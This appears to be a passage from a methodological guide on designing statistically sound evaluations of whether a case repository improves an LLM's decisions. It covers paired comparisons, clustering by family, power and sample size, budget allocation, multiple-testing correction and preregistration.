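For each target, d is 1 if the model decides correctly only with the repository, −1 if it does so only without it, and 0 if both verdicts are right or both are wrong. The average of d is the gain in accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparison because some targets are hard in both conditions, and subtracting removes that shared difficulty. If accuracy is about 70% in both conditions, two separate sets of targets give a variance of 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42 per target. If the conditions differ in correctness on 20% of the same targets, the variance is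 about 0.20, so pairing roughly halves the number of targets needed.

For n targets, Miller's standard error with both pairing and families is

SE = (1/n) √ Σ_c [Σ_i (d_ic − d̄)]²,

where d_ic is the difference for target i in family c and d̄ is the average over all targets. The inner sum adds up the deviations within each family before squaring, so families whose targets all move together increase the error.

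Resampling by family gives a similar result without a formula. The evaluator draws 20 families at random, with replacement, from the original 20, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn family includes all its targets, rewordings and runs in both conditions. The evaluator calculates the gain, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

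Neither method is reliable with very few families. In Qiu's maths test, 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against the usual normal approximation for small evaluations, and found that ordinary resampling also performed poorly.

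### A worked example

An evaluator tests 200 targets in 20 families of ten, once with the repository and once without. The calculation assumes that:

- the families are independent of each other and equal in size;
- the differences d have a correlation of 0.2 within families;
- the two conditions differ in correctness on 20% of targets;
- the normal approximation holds, and the claim concerns this repository only.

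The design effect depends on the correlation between differences within a cluster, which can be quite different from the correlation between scores. With 10 targets per cluster and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 200 targets provide as much information as 200/2.8 ≈ 71 independent ones.

The variance of d is 0.20 minus the square of the gain, and that square is small enough to ignore here. The standard error is therefore √(0.20/71) ≈ 0.053, and the half-width of the 95% interval is 1.96 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10, or about ±10 points. With only 20 families, a t-distribution is safer than a normal distribution and widens the interval to ±11 points.

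Now suppose the true gain is 5 points, because the repository corrects 12.5% of the verdicts and spoils 7.5%. Power is the probability that a test detects such a gain. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false positive, Miller's sample-size formula, multiplied by the design effect, gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20 × 2.8 / 0.05² ≈ 1,760 targets,

or 176 families of ten. The original 200 targets would detect the 5-point gain only about 16% of the time.

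Smaller families need fewer targets in total, as the next table shows for the same correlation and power.

| Targets per family | Design effect | Families needed | Targets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 628 | 628 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 377 | 754 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 226 | 1,130 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 176 | 1,760 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 151 | 3,020 |

However large the families are, the evaluator needs at least 125 of them.

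These numbers depend heavily on the assumed correlation. If it were 0.4 instead of 0.2, families of ten would require about 2,890 targets. A pilot study can estimate the correlation, but it also needs enough families. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources with several problems each, because predictions from six sources had errors ranging from −38% to +20%.

### Dividing a fixed budget

More decisions can mean more families, more cases per family, more rewordings or more runs. With F families, C cases in each, W wordings of each case and R runs of each wording, the variance of the gain is

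v_family/F + v_case/(FC) + v_wording/(FCW) + v_run/(FCWR).

These are parts of the variance of d, whereas the earlier split was of the verdicts. In this illustration they are 0.04, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.10, which add up to the 0.20 in the worked example and give the same within-family correlation.

| Families | Cases per family | Wordings | Runs | Decisions per condition | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
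| 20 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 200 | ±10.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 2,000 | ±9.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2,000 | ±9.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | ±8.9 |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | ±3.3 |

Using ten times as many families cuts the interval's width by more than two-thirds, but the same increase in runs barely narrows it. Adding rewordings narrows it slightly more than adding runs does, because each new wording also comes with a new run.

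Published estimates differ on how much repeated runs help. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems and calculated that even unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found much larger benefits when comparing pairs of models. On 164 programming problems, averaging repeated answers reduced the smallest significant difference from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

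The two results are compatible, because Zhou and colleagues studied the scores of individual models, which vary mainly because some problems are harder than others. Pairing removes much of that variation but leaves the randomness of the runs, so extra runs help more in a paired comparison. Extra runs still can't reduce the variation between families.

Cost matters too, since people have to write and judge each new case. With one case per family, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of runs becomes

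R = √[(v_run / v_other) × (cost of a case / cost of a run)],

where v_other is all the variance that repetition can't reduce. In the illustration, both variances are 0.10. If a new case costs as much as 25 runs in both conditions, the best number is five. It need not be exact. In their programming test, using five runs when about 16 would have been best widened the interval by only 1.3%.

Messing compared ways of allocating an evaluation budget on a multiple-choice test with a known answer key. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions until they ran out and then varying the prompt.

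### One repository or several

A desk that wants to know whether its existing repository works can test just that repository, but a researcher who claims that repositories built in a certain way improve decisions needs to test several, because another set of cases might have produced a different gain.

Suppose the true gain varies between such repositories with a standard deviation of 4 points. For one repository tested on the 1,760 targets, the interval for the general claim is ±1.96 × √(1.8² + 4²) ≈ ±8.6 points. Ten times as many targets would narrow it only to ±7.9, but testing ten repositories on the original targets would narrow it to about ±4. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) likewise notes that adding test items does not reduce the variance from the choice of AI judge.

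Psychologists call a related mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers who ignore variation between words or sentences can mistake a quirk of their sample for a general fact about language, as *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) explains. With only one repository, the evaluator can't estimate how much the gain varies between repositories. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating results from fewer than five independent models as descriptive, and the same caution is reasonable for repositories.

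To get several repositories, the evaluator can randomly divide the stored families into equal parts and test each part on the same targets. The results support claims about repositories of that size from that desk's records, but not about repositories from another desk, whose staff may decide differently.

### Fixing the tests in advance

An evaluator who tries many measures will eventually find one that favours the repository by chance. With five independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

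Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. For k tests, the evaluator compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040. The first is below 0.05/3 (about 0.0167), but the second is above 0.05/2 (0.025), so only the first result is significant, although all three p-values are below 0.05. If the evaluator chooses one main measure in advance, its test needs no correction. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparisons of this kind.

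The plan should also fix the prompts, the scoring code and the rule for success. Yao and colleagues set their measures, tests and success criteria before the main model calls. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked these materials in a file whose version history would reveal any later change. A plan written after many trial runs can still be tailored to the models already tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses this by registering a protocol and then running it on models released later.

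A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small, so the rule for failure needs as much care as the rule for success. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an estimated effect of 27.6 points in a test that could reliably detect only effects of 34.9 points or more, so the result could neither establish nor rule out a 27.6-point effect.

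The evaluator should therefore decide beforehand on the smallest gain worth having. If that is 5 points, an interval entirely below 5 is evidence that the repository's gain is too small, even if the whole interval is above zero. With 1,760 targets the interval is about ±3.5 points, so if the true gain is zero, the study has an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point gain.

### A model study

This specification is for a refund desk with an existing repository. It uses families of five because they need fewer targets than families of ten.

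| Part of the study | Specification |
|---|---|
| Main question | Does adding the repository to the best available policy text raise accuracy on new requests by at least 5 points? |
| Conditions | (1) Policy only. (2) Policy and principles distilled from the three retrieved cases. (3) Policy and those three cases with their recorded verdicts. (4) The same cases, all marked as approved. (5) The same cases, all marked as denied. The evaluator also runs condition 1 twice, to check that the analysis finds no gain where none exists. |
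| Splits | The repository contains decisions up to a fixed date, and the targets are later requests. No family appears on both sides. Separate families serve for tuning the prompts and for the pilot. |
| Reference verdicts | Three people judge each target from the policy, without seeing any model's decision, and settle disagreements by discussion. They also judge the precedents. The evaluator reports agreement with the desk's own verdicts separately. |
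| Main measure | Accuracy in condition 3 minus accuracy in condition 1, with a 95% interval from resampling by family. |
| Secondary measures | Condition 3 minus condition 2 in accuracy; condition 4 minus condition 5 in approval rate; and the change in variance across rewordings from condition 1 to condition 3. Holm's correction covers all three. The evaluator also plots accuracy by distance to the nearest precedent. |
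| Sample | 230 families of five targets, or 1,150 in total, with one run per condition. This assumes 20% disagreement and a correlation of 0.2. A pilot with 30 other families checks both figures, and the evaluator enlarges the sample if either is higher. |
| Rewordings and runs | One target from each of 100 families, in four wordings with five runs each, under conditions 1 and 3. |
| Draws of the repository | Five random fifths of the stored families, each tested on all targets. The evaluator reports the spread of the gains without a significance test. |
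| Result in favour | The interval for the main measure lies above zero and reaches 5 points or more. |
| Result against | The whole interval lies below 5 points. |
| Inconclusive result | The interval includes both zero and 5 points. |
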